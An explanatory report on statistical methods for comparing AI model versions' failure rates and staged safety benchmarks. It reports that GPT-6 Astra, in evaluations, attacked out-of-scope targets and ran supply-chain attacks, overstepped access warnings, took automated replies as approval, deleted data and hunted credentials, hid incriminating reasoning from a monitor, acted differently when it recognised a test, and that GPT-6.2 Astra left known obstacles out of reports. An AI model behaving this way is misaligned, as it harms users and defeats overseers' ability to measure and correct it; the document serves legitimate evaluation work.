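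A non-inferiority test, which drug trials also use, checks whether the new version's failure rate has risen by less than a margin the evaluator chose in advance. The new version passes only if the upper confidence bound on the rise is below that margin. If both versions really fail 0.1% of the time and the margin is 0.05 percentage points, the evaluator needs about 49,000 responses from each version to give the new one an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 0.01 points requires about 1.2 million from each. Choosing the margin, like setting the pass mark of a staged benchmark, means deciding how much harm to accept.

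Small permitted rises in the failure rate can also add up. If each of ten successive versions is 0.05 percentage points worse than the last, a failure rate of 0.1% climbs to 0.6%, even though no version exceeds the margin. The evaluator should therefore also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the safest version so far.

### Checking results as they come in

These sample sizes assume that the evaluator fixes the number of responses in advance and checks the result once. In practice, people watch the results arrive and stop when they see something interesting. An evaluator who runs a 5% test after each of ten equal batches has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who checks continuously and indefinitely is certain to get one eventually.

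Their solution treats testing as betting. The evaluator starts with a fortune of 1 and uses each test to bet that the system falls short of its required pass rate. If the system meets the requirement, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the fortune ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At the 5% level, the evaluator can stop and conclude that the system falls short as soon as the fortune reaches 20, regardless of how often they have looked at the results or how they chose each test case. Statisticians call such a fortune an e-process.

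In the simplest version, the fortune after t results is

E = ∏ p(Yₖ; q − δ) / p(Yₖ; q), with k running from 1 to t.

Here Yₖ is the kth result, q is the required pass rate, q − δ is the lower pass rate that the evaluator suspects, and p(Yₖ; q) is the probability of that result if the pass rate is q. Suppose q is 99% and the suspected rate is 95%. Each failure multiplies the fortune by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Three failures in the first 40 results bring the fortune to about 27, which is enough to stop and reject the claim of 99%.

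To look for a regression, an evaluator could set q to the old version's pass rate, if earlier tests measured it precisely. If the failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.2%, the fortune will take roughly 8,000 responses to reach 20.

Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor search for weak spots by choosing each case based on earlier results. The auditor places two bets. The first is against the claim that every sizeable group of inputs meets the required pass rate, and winning it shows that the system has a weak spot. The second is against the claim that the auditor's search will settle on a weak spot within a budget of m cases, and winning it means that the system has passed this audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully decide the second bet before case m.

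In a test on science questions, using a simulated model that was worse at chemistry, an adaptive auditor that updated its predictions after every result detected the weakness much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. An auditor that was given the location of the weakness in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases. Another audit examined a real system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement.

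The auditors with fixed plans often passed a system that had a weak spot. How much a pass tells us depends on how good the search was, and Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming general robustness after a weak audit. The weak spots in these experiments were also large, each covering at least 5% of inputs, with accuracy well below the requirement. Twenty cases would be unlikely to reveal a much rarer failure, such as one that happens once in 10,000 uses.

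Other tools stop a test once the estimate is good enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released one called optstop, which continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable. For rare failures, a stable estimate can be misleading, because the count stays at zero until the first failure occurs.

### What has to stay fixed

A change in score shows a change in the model only if everything else about the test stayed the same. That includes the prompts, the judge, the software around the model, and sampling settings such as temperature, reasoning effort and the number of attempts.

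OpenAI's card for Astra shows how much a model's instructions can affect the apparent improvement between versions. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of tasks. Adding a policy on when to ask for confirmation reduced this to 8.0%. The same policy reduced Astra's rate from 3.4% to 3.0%. With the policy for both, Astra's rate was 2.7 times lower than Sol's. Comparing Sol without the policy to Astra with it would have made the improvement look more than sixfold.

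Settings and scoring rules change too. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents now tracks 11 categories of misalignment instead of 6. OpenAI also renamed the card's section on how models reason about being graded and removed a plot from it that compared models. It corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because the original test was misconfigured.

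OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new scores, and it reruns older models for each card. A trend built by copying one number from each card may therefore reflect changes in the tests. The 24-month trend that Rabanser and colleagues found is easier to interpret because they ran all the models through the same tests.

Evaluators can rerun an old version only if it is still available. If it isn't, they can still score its stored responses with a new judge, which corrects for a change in the judge but not for a change in the prompts.

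### When a test set wears out

Even a perfectly stable test stops being useful for measuring progress once models pass nearly all of it. If the current version fails on one prompt in 1,000, the test can't show a significant improvement even if the next version never fails. For this reason, OpenAI has retired two tests of prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. On a newer test of the same risk, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, so that test may soon stop being useful for measuring progress too. A test that models nearly always pass can still reveal a regression, though, and is usually cheap to keep running.

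Replacement tests often consist of prompts that earlier models failed, which makes successors look safer than they are. Suppose an old version has a 1% chance of failing on each of 10,000 prompts. An evaluator runs each prompt once and keeps the 100 or so that produced failures. A successor that behaves identically will fail on about one of these 100, which will look like a hundredfold improvement.

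Resampling the old version on the chosen prompts removes this illusion, but it doesn't help if the prompts exploit a quirk of the old version, since the new one may have different quirks that nobody has looked for. OpenAI acknowledges that its fixed set of jailbreaks puts older models at a disadvantage, because attackers wrote the prompts to break those models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, to test whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on.

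An evaluator who replaces a test set can continue the series by running at least one version on both the old and new sets. Statisticians link price indexes in the same way when the basket of goods changes.

| Version | Failure rate on old set | Failure rate on new set | Linked series |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | | 4% |
| B | 2% | | 2% |
| C | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| D | | 5% | 0.5% |

Version C fails ten times as often on the new set as on the old one, so D's 5% on the new set corresponds to about 0.5% on the old. This conversion is only as precise as C's results. If C's 1% came from 10 failures in 1,000 prompts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and that uncertainty affects every later value in the series.

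It is better to run two versions on both sets. If D failed on 0.9% of the old set, the two sets would be measuring different weaknesses and no single factor could link them. OpenAI made a start on this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the updated tests to Astra's card.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Astra's card contains enough side-by-side results to compare it with Sol. The table gives 95% confidence intervals where OpenAI published counts.

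| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 73 of 54,218: 0.135% (0.106–0.169%) | 34 of 54,218: 0.063% (0.043–0.088%) |
| False data labels in a research task | 36 of 100: 36% (27–46%) | 17 of 10,000: 0.17% (0.10–0.27%) |
| Attack on a planted target outside a hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working around an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Working around an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |

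The coding result is the most relevant to real use because OpenAI replayed tasks from its own staff. "Severe" means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra had 53% fewer severe flags, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% for the reduction. A paired test on the same tasks might narrow that interval, but it would require knowing how many tasks led to flags for both models.

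The judge may have caught a smaller share of Astra's failures than of Sol's, because it relied on the models' written reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. If the judge caught 80% of Sol's severe failures but only 50% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 68 for Astra, a fall of 25%. Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model mentioned it, the fall was 57%, which suggests that the test awareness the models mentioned does not explain the improvement.

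Astra also searched for credentials more often, a regression that the total doesn't show. Neither model had a flag at the highest severity level, where misbehaviour is part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, this shows only that such flags are rarer than about one in 18,000 tasks.

Apollo Research ran the test with false data labels, and the results differ by more than chance can explain. But Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often mentioned being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

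### A test where the newer model did worse

AISI found a change in the opposite direction. Its test checks whether a model will attack targets outside a simulated cybersecurity exercise without being asked to. The exercise is difficult, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results from September. A supply-chain attack spreads malicious code through software that others use. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block such activity, and no real systems were at risk.

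Help Net Security gives the percentages but not the number of runs. The percentages would fit, for example, 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol. The 95% intervals would then be about 17–44% for Astra and 1–17% for Sol. That would be good evidence that the attack rate rose from Sol to Astra, but zero attacks in 48 runs for GPT-5.5 would not show that it was safer than Sol.

The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's card reports AISI results from before Astra's release, in which the model attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%, with an interval from 0.05% to 1.4%). The 12% and 29.2% figures presumably come from different versions of the test, so they shouldn't be treated as a series.

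Astra's higher rate could reflect greater skill as well as greater willingness, since AISI counts only attacks that the model manages to complete. A December test, in which AISI gave three models a task that did call for an attack, provided evidence of the difference in skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol never did. To separate willingness from skill, an evaluator would also need to count attempted attacks.

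Astra often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, but it sometimes took an automated reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. A developer who averaged these results with those in OpenAI's table could easily report an overall improvement and miss the regression.

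### The next system card

OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A series of only released models leaves out regressions like this one. It also misses changes between major releases, such as the October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

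OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, the successor to GPT-6 Astra's card, on 17 November 2026. In passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI also found regressions in jailbreak resistance and then adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

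thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. This would follow if models behave better when they recognise a test. If neither version ever fails a test it recognises, and both have a measured failure rate of 1%, a rise in the share recognised from half to three quarters means that the failure rate on the other tests has doubled from 2% to 4%. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether something like this happened with GPT-6.2.

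SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, caught one regression before release by repeating a test it had used on earlier models. The test, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), consisted of requests for help evading screening. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, earlier models had refused these requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The fix is encouraging, although a new set of requests would test it better than the set that revealed the problem.

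### How much old evidence carries over

If every update invalidated all earlier evidence, a product updated every few weeks could never build up much of a safety record. Engineers have long used reliability growth models to combine test results from a system that they repair during testing. Pan and colleagues propose applying these models to AI, treating retraining, a new policy or tighter permissions as repairs.

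Two models are especially common. The Goel–Okumoto model assumes that a program starts with a limited number of faults and that testers remove each one when it causes a failure. The expected number of failures by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the expected total number of faults and b is the rate at which each one turns up. The current failure rate is a·b·e^(−bt).

The Crow-AMSAA model, which takes its second name from a US Army analysis group, assumes a power law instead:

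N(t) = λt^β, with a current failure rate of λβt^(β−1).

A value of β below 1 means that failures are becoming less frequent.

Suppose a system fails 40 times in 1,000 hours of testing and repair, and its current failure rate is about 0.02 per hour, or one failure every 50 hours. Crow-AMSAA fits these figures with β = 0.5 and λ = 1.26, and Goel–Okumoto fits them with a = 56 and b = 0.00126. At 500 hours, the two curves predict 28 and 26 failures, so the data could hardly distinguish them. But at 10,000 hours, Crow-AMSAA predicts one failure every 158 hours, while Goel–Okumoto predicts one every 4 million hours. A forecast that far ahead depends almost entirely on the choice of model.

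Even a modest extrapolation works only if repairs remove faults without adding many new ones. This is roughly true when a programmer corrects a line of code and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. But retraining a language model changes its behaviour on all inputs at once, so it can fix one failure and create another on a request that the old version handled well. Growth models are therefore better suited to repairs around the model, such as blocking a tool or tightening a permission.

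Another approach is to state how the new failure rate is likely to relate to the old one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) does this for driverless cars that receive a major software update or move to a new environment. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief. The assessor therefore doesn't have to specify a complete prior distribution, which few people could justify.

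Someone who is 95% sure that the old version fails fewer than three times per million uses, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse, can be at least 85% sure that the new version also meets that limit. Tests of the new version can raise this figure. The 90% confidence needs its own justification, perhaps from a record of how often similar updates have caused regressions.

### Why fewer disengagements may not mean a safer car

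Companies that test driverless cars often count disengagements, the occasions when control passes from the car to a human driver. These are much more common than crashes, so a trend appears quickly. Zhao and colleagues used growth models to predict future disengagements. They found the predictions valuable for planning but argue against basing safety decisions directly on them.

Disengagement counts are a flawed measure of safety because a disengagement can be a success, in which the car or its driver noticed trouble in time. Suppose an old version meets 101 dangerous situations per million miles and hands over control in 100 of them, while a new version meets 53 and hands over control in 50. Disengagements have fallen by half, but dangerous situations in which nobody takes over have risen from one to three per million miles.

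The count also changes when drivers trust the system more or a company chooses easier roads. Similarly, if users interrupt a coding agent less often after an update, the agent may have improved, or the users may have stopped checking what it does.

### How often retraining goes wrong

When a company retrains a model for each customer, or whenever new data arrive, the quality of each new version is also uncertain, because a different random seed produces a different model even with the same data and settings. Some training runs go badly. A safety filter from a bad run may flag nothing, and its output would then look the same as that of a working filter that had nothing to flag.

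*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models. No model's documentation reported how often training produced a bad model, and only three gave results from more than one run. The paper proposes a "recipe card" that states how often models trained from a given recipe (the base model, data, software and settings) miss a required score.

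The developer first chooses the score, the largest acceptable share of bad runs ε, and the chance δ of wrongly approving a recipe that exceeds it. If no run misses the required score, the number of runs needed is

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

This is 22 runs when both values are 10%, 59 when they are 5%, and 459 when they are 1%. The logic is the same as for a clean test, except that each trial is an entire training run, and every run counts, including those the developer would rather discard.

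Choi and colleagues tested the idea on 36 recipes for detecting invented answers, running each one 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. The required score was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They set both ε and δ to 10%.

BERT-base, a small language model, had no bad runs in 59. The upper bound on its rate of bad runs was 3.8%, so it passed. DeBERTa-v3-base had three bad runs, about 5%, but its upper bound was 11.0%, which was too high to pass. Under the recipe card, nine of the 36 recipes passed. A rule based only on average scores would have passed 27, including 15 that produced a bad model more than 10% of the time. One of these 15 had an average of 0.884 even though 12 of its 59 runs scored below 0.70.

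The method can also reject good recipes. A recipe that goes wrong in 5% of runs, which is well within the limit, has only about a 40% chance of approval when tested with 59 runs.

A result also applies only to the data used to produce it. When Choi and colleagues applied the successful BERT-base procedure to other data, 20 of 29 runs missed the required score on dialogue and 5 of 29 missed it on summaries. Changing the settings can matter as much as changing the data. For Mistral-7B, a different recipe reduced the share of bad runs from 21% to 2%.

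Developers of the largest models can't afford to repeat a full training run 22 times, so recipe cards don't solve the problem of comparing GPT-6 Astra with its successor. The cards are more practical for the smaller models that often protect a large one, such as a filter for dangerous requests. The filter's required score could be a maximum rate of missed dangerous requests, and the developer would need enough test prompts to measure that rate in every run.

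## Benchmarks that raise the safety requirement by steps

Comparing two versions can show which one fails less often, but someone still has to decide how rarely a version must fail. A staged benchmark sets that requirement in steps. If a developer's current system fails once in 50 requests, a target of one failure in 100,000 is too far away to guide the developer's work. The next version could plausibly reach one in 100, and the developer could then aim for one in 1,000.

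For each stage, the designers of the benchmark have to specify:

- which failures count, and the scoring rule that identifies them
- the highest acceptable failure rate, and the confidence with which the test must show it
- the conditions, such as the mix of inputs, the software around the model and the skill of any attackers
- the number of trials, and how many failures the system may have
- what happens after a pass or a failure, including whether the developer may try again.

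Without the last item, the benchmark is only a grading scale. It may inform buyers, but it doesn't commit the developer to anything.

### What can change from stage to stage

The simplest kind of staged benchmark lowers the permitted failure rate at each stage and keeps everything else the same. Another kind keeps the rate the same and makes the conditions harder, for example by moving from plain harmful requests to a fixed set of jailbreaks and then to attackers who adapt. Adaptive attackers can make the test much harder. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which the effectiveness of attack prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. Techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others, so a fixed set of jailbreaks may badly understate how easily a particular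 model can be jailbroken.

Designers can also set a separate limit for each class of severity, as aviation regulators do. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the US building standard ASCE/SEI 7-22 also has different target probabilities for different types of structural failure. A chatbot might pass only if fewer than one in 1,000 replies are rude and fewer than one in 100,000 contain dangerous medical advice.

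Finally, the requirement can rise with the system's autonomy. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in one task out of 10,000, and a human reviewer stops 90% of these attempts. One task in 100,000 then ends in harm. Without the reviewer, the agent would have to attempt harmful actions one-tenth as often to keep the rate of harm the same.

Each stage should change only one of these things, or a developer whose system fails won't know which change was responsible.

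### A ladder from two to five nines

The steps below all use the same conditions and 95% confidence, so a system whose failure rate is exactly at a step's limit has a 5% chance of passing that step.

| Stage | Failure rate must be below | Trials if no failures allowed | Trials if one allowed | Trials if two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nines | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Three nines | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
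| Four nines | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| Five nines | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

The four clean tests take about 333,000 trials in total, 90% of them in the last stage. The early stages can therefore reject bad systems with relatively few trials. A system that fails once in 50 requests has only about a 0.2% chance of passing the first stage.

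Tests that permit no failures also reject many good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 requests, a tenth of the rate the three-nines stage allows, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. If the evaluator allows one failure in 4,740 trials, the chance of wrongly rejecting this system falls to about 8%. Allowing two failures in 6,300 trials lowers it to about 3%. The protection against unsafe systems stays the same, provided the evaluator fixes the number of trials and permitted failures in advance.

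A system that barely meets the requirement will usually fail the test. Even a system that fails once in 2,000 requests, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing the clean three-nines test. Developers therefore need to aim for a failure rate well below the limit or run more trials.

### Fourteen attempts at the same stage

A developer that fails a stage will change its system and try again. Suppose it submits 14 versions in turn, and each of them fails exactly once in 1,000 requests. Each has a 5% chance of passing the three-nines stage by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is

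1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%.

An honest developer may believe each time that it has fixed the problem, and the version that finally passes will look like a success.

One remedy is a fixed error budget, which limits the chance of a wrong pass across all attempts combined. If the budget is 5% and the developer may try 14 times, the chance of a wrong pass on each attempt is limited to 5%/14, or about 0.36%. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability with no failures then takes about 5,630 trials per attempt instead of 2,995. This reduces the overall risk from 51% to 5% with less than twice as many trials per attempt.

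If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the evaluator can use half of the remaining error allowance each time, with 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. At three nines, a test with no failures takes about 3,690 trials on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes about 690 more than the one before.

An error budget doesn't help if the developer can train on the test prompts. A version that fails once in 500 requests will fail on about six of 2,995 prompts. If the developer sees those six and trains the model to refuse them, the next version may pass the same test and still fail once in 500 on other prompts. Each attempt therefore needs prompts that the developer hasn't seen, drawn the same way as the old ones. The evaluator can publish the prompts after each attempt so that the developer can still learn from its failures.

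Using fresh prompts is practical at the lower stages, but a clean test at five nines would need at least 300,000 of them for every attempt. An evaluator would probably have to generate most of these from templates or with a language model, and many would be near-copies that add little evidence.

### AILuminate's grades

The best-known graded safety benchmark is AILuminate, from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crimes, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Each test consists of one prompt and one response, and a group of specially trained language models classifies whether the response breaks the rules. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, and developers can practise on another 12,000 public ones.

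Most grades depend on how a system's score compares with a reference score. Ghosh and colleagues set the reference by taking the two best-scoring systems among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and using the worse of the two scores. Only the top grade has a fixed limit. The last two columns show what the grades would mean for two invented reference scores.

| Grade | Violating responses | If the reference violates 2% | If the reference violates 1% |
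|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference | 1–3% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3–6% | 1.5–3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more | 3% or more |

The reference should improve over time, which would raise the requirement without anyone having to agree on a new number. A chatbot that violates the rules in 2% of responses would drop from Good to Fair if the reference improved from 2% to 1%, even though the chatbot hadn't changed. "Good" therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed failure rate. MLCommons describes it as a competitive level of safety "given the present state of the art". If the reference fell below 0.2%, Very Good would be harder to earn than Excellent.

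The Excellent grade is easier to interpret. A system can earn it with up to 12 violating responses out of 12,000. If the prompts were independent and the judge made no mistakes, 12 violations would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.16%, so the grade doesn't quite establish three nines (99.9% of responses without a violation). That would require six or fewer violations. With no violations, the upper bound would be about one in 4,000.

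MLCommons also grades each hazard separately. If the prompts were spread evenly, each hazard would have 1,000, and a system could earn Excellent with one violation. The upper bound on its violation rate would then be 0.47%, so a system graded Excellent for indiscriminate weapons could still give a dangerous answer to about one in 210 such requests.

The judge's errors make the top grade, Excellent, harder to earn. Ghosh and colleagues designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags harmless responses. If it flagged 0.5% of them, a perfect chatbot would have about 60 apparent violations and couldn't earn Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the same judge also evaluates the reference system's responses, which reduces the effect on the relative grades.

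It doesn't remove the effect, though. Suppose the reference actually violates the rules in 1% of responses and a new chatbot in 0.2%, which should earn the chatbot a Very Good. If the judge catches every violation but also flags 2% of harmless responses, the measured rates become about 3.0% and 2.2%. The chatbot then has 74% as many apparent violations as the reference, which earns only a Good. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

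To prevent gaming, AILuminate forbids developers from tuning a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, or advertising a grade for a system whose instructions or filters differ from those of the one MLCommons tested. Breaking these rules can lead to a permanent ban. However, according to its checklist of safeguards, version 1.0 did not adopt a very low limit on evaluations per developer, so repeated attempts could still be a problem.

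### When a high score triggers a closer look

A staged benchmark can also determine how much testing a system needs. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. In its first stage, the developer runs cheap benchmarks of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The model stays in this stage only if it scores below the limit on every benchmark and has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

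METR leaves the limits blank and lists reference scores beside them. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. METR wants developers to set limits well below scores like these.

If a model reaches any of the limits, the developer does a fuller evaluation. It has to identify tasks that a dangerous model could do and show that its own model can't do them, even after a serious effort to get the model to succeed, including extra training. A committee and an outside organisation review the result. The developer repeats the evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times as much effective computing power as the last one evaluated. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities, it stops further frontier development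 until it can.

Requiring a low score on every benchmark is a sensible precaution against a capable model scoring low by luck. Suppose the limit on a 100-question test is 50%. A model that answers 55% of such questions correctly on average has about a 13% chance of scoring below the limit. With three independent tests like this, its chance of scoring below all three limits is about 0.2%. The rule will also send some harmless models to the fuller evaluation, which takes time and money but does not reduce safety.

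These scores are evidence that a model lacks the skill to cause certain catastrophes, which is a good reason to test less for those. They don't measure a failure rate, and the same model could still encourage self-harm once in 100 conversations.

### Pass marks in company policies

Most developers define their stages in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that nine have thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft, for example, sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk, and argues that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science is at an early stage.

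New rules also call for thresholds. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds. Neither provision sets a permitted failure rate.

METR reports that xAI and Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than the others. Magic, which develops coding models, combines benchmarks with descriptions of dangerous capabilities, such as enabling a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent. A benchmark score for such a capability is not a failure rate, and neither are the scores in METR's template.

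xAI's 2025 framework did contain permitted failure rates. A critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes both. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries", and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will state things it doesn't believe.

These requirements are very weak. If a model answers one restricted query in 20 and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 14 queries has a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. The post calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

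It also describes how xAI argued that the MASK results of its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concerns because the company didn't expect wide use of the model as a general assistant. But the framework's limit applied to deployment in general and had no exception for coding models. A limit offers little protection if the developer can decide after the test whether it applies.

xAI's current framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, has no numerical pass marks. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins, and bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. A company can reasonably want to look beyond one number, and the old numbers were poor. But outsiders could at least check whether a model had met them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even under attack, and readers of the new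 framework can't tell what refusal rate would have stopped its release.

| Scheme | Pass mark | Nines | Clean trials needed to show it | What a pass leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, Excellent (MLCommons) | At most 0.1% violations | 3 | 2,995 | Top grade |
| AILuminate, Good (MLCommons) | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | Not fixed | Not fixed | Middle grade |
| Pre-frontier template (METR) | Below every benchmark limit | None | None | No fuller evaluation yet |
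| 2025 framework, restricted queries (xAI's critic) | Under 1 in 20 answered | 1.3 | 59 | Deployment |
| 2025 framework, MASK (xAI's critic) | Under 1 in 2 dishonest | 0.3 | 5 | Deployment |
| 2026 framework (xAI) | No number | None | None | Deployment |

### Nines as a unit of progress

Terence Tao's *Nines of safety* offers a common unit for such pass marks. The unit is useful mainly because the nines from independent precautions add up. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests (two nines) and a separate filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers that get through (one nine), together they provide three nines. Tao suggests that people debating a precaution should ask how many nines it adds rather than whether it is certain to work.

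Nines also make some differences easier to see than percentages do. Raising a success rate from 98% to 99% halves the failures and adds 0.3 nines, while going from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.01. Tao rounds to the nearest tenth of a nine because risk estimates are rarely more precise than that. A tenth of a nine is a change of about 20% to 25% in the failure rate.

Adding nines, like multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts, works only if the failures are independent. If a filter misses many of the same requests as the model, and so stops only half of the harmful answers that reach it, it adds 0.3 nines instead of one.

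Nines are also easy to average wrongly. If a system has five nines on half of its requests and one nine on the other half, the average is three nines, but the system fails on about 5% of all requests, which is 1.3 nines. Evaluators should average the failure rates first and then convert the result to nines. If a test has no failures, they should convert the upper confidence bound on the failure rate, because an observed rate of zero would convert to infinitely many nines.

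### Do the steps help?

Ghosh and colleagues expect benchmarks like theirs to give developers a baseline, realistic goals and a way to report progress. They set the limit for Excellent beyond what current systems achieved, to encourage improvement. A single distant target would hide that improvement. A developer that cut its system's failure rate from 2% to 0.1% would have made it 20 times safer, but the system would still almost certainly fail a five-nines test. On a staged benchmark, the system would probably pass the first stage, and the developer could see how far it was from the second.

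Developers may train their systems for the test. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed measures invite "metric gaming and target fixation". For example, a chatbot that refuses every question containing the word "knife" might pass a stage on violent crime but would also refuse harmless questions about cooking. Hidden prompts make it harder to train for the test, and evaluators can also require the system to answer a set of harmless requests. Even so, developers can learn the style of the hidden prompts from the practice set. An evaluator could check for this by writing some of the hidden prompts in a completely different style and comparing the failure rates.

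A pass also provides little evidence about rarer failures. The essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that society will depend on AI so heavily that a perfect track record is "necessary yet insufficient", because past observations cover only a tiny share of the situations AI will encounter. A calculation partly supports this argument. If all failure rates were considered equally likely before testing, a system that has passed the clean three-nines test would have only about a 9% chance of passing the clean four-nines test without further improvement.

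Commenters on the essay disagreed about how many nines AI can reach. One thought that even two were extremely hard to reach, and that a system that reached three would soon drop below that level as its inputs changed. The same commenter pointed out that self-driving cars have become roughly as safe as human drivers, who crash about once in 100,000 miles and pass several hazards in each mile. That suggests about six nines per hazard. Reaching that level took a great deal of work on one task, however, and a general-purpose chatbot can fail in far more ways.

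A developer can respond to this criticism by claiming only the failure rate it has tested and leaving a margin. Yu and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the rate in use and applying a safety factor, as engineers do. With a factor of ten, a product that needs three nines in use would have to pass the four-nines stage. The developer also needs evidence that the factor is large enough. When OpenAI replayed real conversations to forecast failures, its worst forecast was about 21 times too low, so a factor of ten would not always have been enough.

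The hardest objection to answer is that a more capable system can fail in ways that the benchmark's stages don't cover. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 could be less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 couldn't have helped anyone design a weapon. Ghosh and colleagues saw a related problem in a pilot test that paired images with text, such as a picture of a bleach bottle with the question "Should I drink this?" Some open models seemed "safe by accident", because they misunderstood the request instead of recognising the danger. A successor that understood the request might answer it, and so fail a stage that the weaker model had passed.

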